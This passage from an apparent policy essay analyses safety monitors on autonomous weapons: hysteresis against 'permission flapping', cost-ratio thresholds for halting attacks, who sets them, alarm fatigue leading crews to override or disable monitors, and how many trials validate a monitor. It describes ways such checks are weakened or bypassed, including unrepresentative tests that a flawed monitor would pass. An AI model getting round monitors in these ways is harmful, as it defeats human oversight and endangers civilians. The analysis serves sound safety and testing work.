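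When a monitor's evidence hovers around its threshold, a weapon can repeatedly lose and regain permission to attack. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping" in his Modern War Institute article. The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which sets one threshold for leaving a state and a stricter one for returning. For example, a munition might lose permission when the estimated probability of an anomaly rises above 2 per cent, and regain it only after the estimate has stayed below 0.5 per cent for ten seconds.

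Hysteresis helps because a system that switches too quickly between modes can become unstable even if each mode is stable by itself, as *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains. The system avoids this by staying in each mode long enough on average. But with too much hysteresis, a munition that needs ten minutes of perfect data may never regain permission to engage.

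Oktenli's rule of withdrawing permission at once and restoring it slowly is a form of hysteresis. A weapon would regain permission only after sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new operator input or some combination of these. He also wants each permission tied to the evidence that justified it. If a munition gets permission to attack one track and the tracker then switches to another vehicle, the permission should lapse. Testers would plot the weapon's permissions during simulated jamming to see whether they return too early.

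Withdrawing permission immediately conflicts with persistence rules, which delay a halt to avoid false ones. If the mandatory checks include a noisy score with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate per frame, a munition that needs ten seconds without an alarm to regain permission will lose it repeatedly. Short bursts of jamming would have the same effect.

The cost rule can reconcile the two. Withholding release for ten seconds during a search is a much smaller loss than abandoning an attack, perhaps a tenth as large. If missing an anomaly is 50 times as bad as abandoning an attack, the threshold for a pause is 0.1/50.1, or 0.2 per cent, while the threshold for abandoning the attack is still 2 per cent. A munition can therefore pause on weak evidence and use CUSUM to determine whether to abandon the attack. An expired clock or a lost position fix gives few false alarms, so the weapon can act on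 it at once. During the dive, there may be no time to pause with so little loss.

### A ship's gun and a munition near a town

The Phalanx is an automatic gun that ships use as a last defence against incoming missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), lists it among systems with autonomous functions that states have fielded for decades. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 20 people on average, and firing at a friendly aircraft by mistake kills two. The threshold is

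20 / (20 + 2) ≈ 91 per cent

so the gun should hold fire only if a mistake is very likely.

For a munition searching near a town, suppose that sparing a real launcher leads to 0.2 deaths on average, because another weapon will probably destroy it later, and that attacking the wrong vehicle kills ten people. The threshold for halting is then 0.2/10.2, or about 2 per cent, so the same evidence from the same monitor should stop the munition but let the gun fire.

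Both errors have happened with the Phalanx. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

A ship with a high threshold for halting must still heed some warnings. If 99 of every 100 aircraft on a certain path are friendly jets returning to their carrier, the chance that firing is a mistake is about 99 per cent before any other evidence arrives, so even the gun should hold fire unless its commander has strong evidence of a missile.

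### Who should set the costs?

Engineers can calculate a threshold from the harm assigned to each type of error, but they have no special knowledge of how many false halts one civilian life is worth. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold as the stakes rise.

In his US Army War College study, Deveraux gives much of the responsibility to commanders. He says that planned attacks in areas where civilians may be present require high certainty about the target, while troops who are being overrun can accept less. He also opposes reserving every decision to use autonomous weapons for the most senior officials, and suggests varying release authority by theatre and type of weapon.

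This fits the cost rule, since a false halt does more harm when troops are about to die. Elkan likewise lets the cost of an error vary from case to case, for example with the size of a card payment. But a commander under attack is also the person most tempted to undervalue strangers in a town, who would be harmed by a missed anomaly and have no say in the threshold.

A reasonable compromise would be for governments to take legal advice, set a minimum ratio for each kind of area, and let commanders choose a more cautious one. A commander who wanted to go below the minimum would need approval from someone not under fire. The weapon should record the setting, so that investigators can later tell whether a failure came from the monitor or from the chosen ratio.

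The law also allows an attacker to weigh the harm of a false halt against the harm of a missed anomaly only while there is real uncertainty. If it becomes apparent that the target is a protected hospital, the attacker has to cancel the attack, however valuable it seemed. A low estimate of the civilian lives at stake cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

### When people stop believing the alarm

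Crews get tired of false alarms. They may have to re-authorise a munition after it halts, and they may be able to change its threshold or switch off the monitor before the next launch.

In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave volunteers alarms that were right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Most volunteers responded to roughly that share of the alarms. If operators did the same with the monitor whose halts are justified one time in six, they would accept one halt in six and override the rest. Unless they could tell which halts were justified, the number of anomalies stopped in 1,000 engagements would fall from 9.5 to about 1.6.

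People also turn alarms off. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet crashed into a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. A ground system should have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted it because of needless alarms. The National Transportation Safety Board named this restriction as a contributing factor. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its chief electronics technician told investigators that managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because they did not want false alarms waking people at night.

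False alarms do not always have this effect. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a study of nearly 500 collision alerts at US air traffic control centres. Almost half the alerts were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers could watch the traffic themselves and often acted before the alert. An operator whose only view comes from the munition's camera cannot check alerts independently, so the laboratory result may apply better to that operator.

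Designers can help by telling the operator why the weapon halted and supplying evidence from another source. An operator can investigate "position uncertain by 400 metres" but mostly has to guess what "anomaly detected" means. An army could also forbid crews to switch off a monitor in the field, but if five in six halts are false, crews will have a strong reason to look for a way round the rule.

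### What 300 trials can prove

The calculation that gave 299 failure-free runs for a whole munition also applies to its monitor. If testers expose the monitor to 300 anomalies and it misses none, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent. To claim fewer than 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 trials without a miss.

Good monitors can also fail this test. One that misses only 0.5 per cent of anomalies, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. If the testers allow one miss, they need 473 trials to support the same claim. They should choose the number of trials beforehand, because continuing until the results look good would weaken the evidence.

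If anomalies occur in 1 per cent of engagements, testers would need about 30,000 engagements to encounter 300 of them. Waiting for that many to occur naturally would take far too long, so testers have to stage them. The result then holds only for anomalies like those they staged. For example, testers who run 300 trials in snow don't learn how well the monitor detects decoys. They also can't count 300 frames of the same tank in snow as 300 trials, because a monitor that misses the first frame will probably miss the rest.

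The testers would need 1,800 trials to make the claim separately for each of six kinds of anomaly. Mixing 50 of each kind into one set of 300 takes fewer trials but proves less. A monitor that missed every decoy heated to match the launcher would still pass if all 50 decoys in the test were cold.

Records from weapons in service can add evidence that staged trials lack. Deveraux suggests a database of mishaps with autonomous weapons, modelled on the US military's aviation safety database. To help set thresholds, it would also have to record halts, with a later judgement on whether each was justified. Otherwise the army would learn when a munition hit a bus but not when one wrongly halted an attack on a launcher, and each revision of the threshold would tend to make the weapons more cautious.
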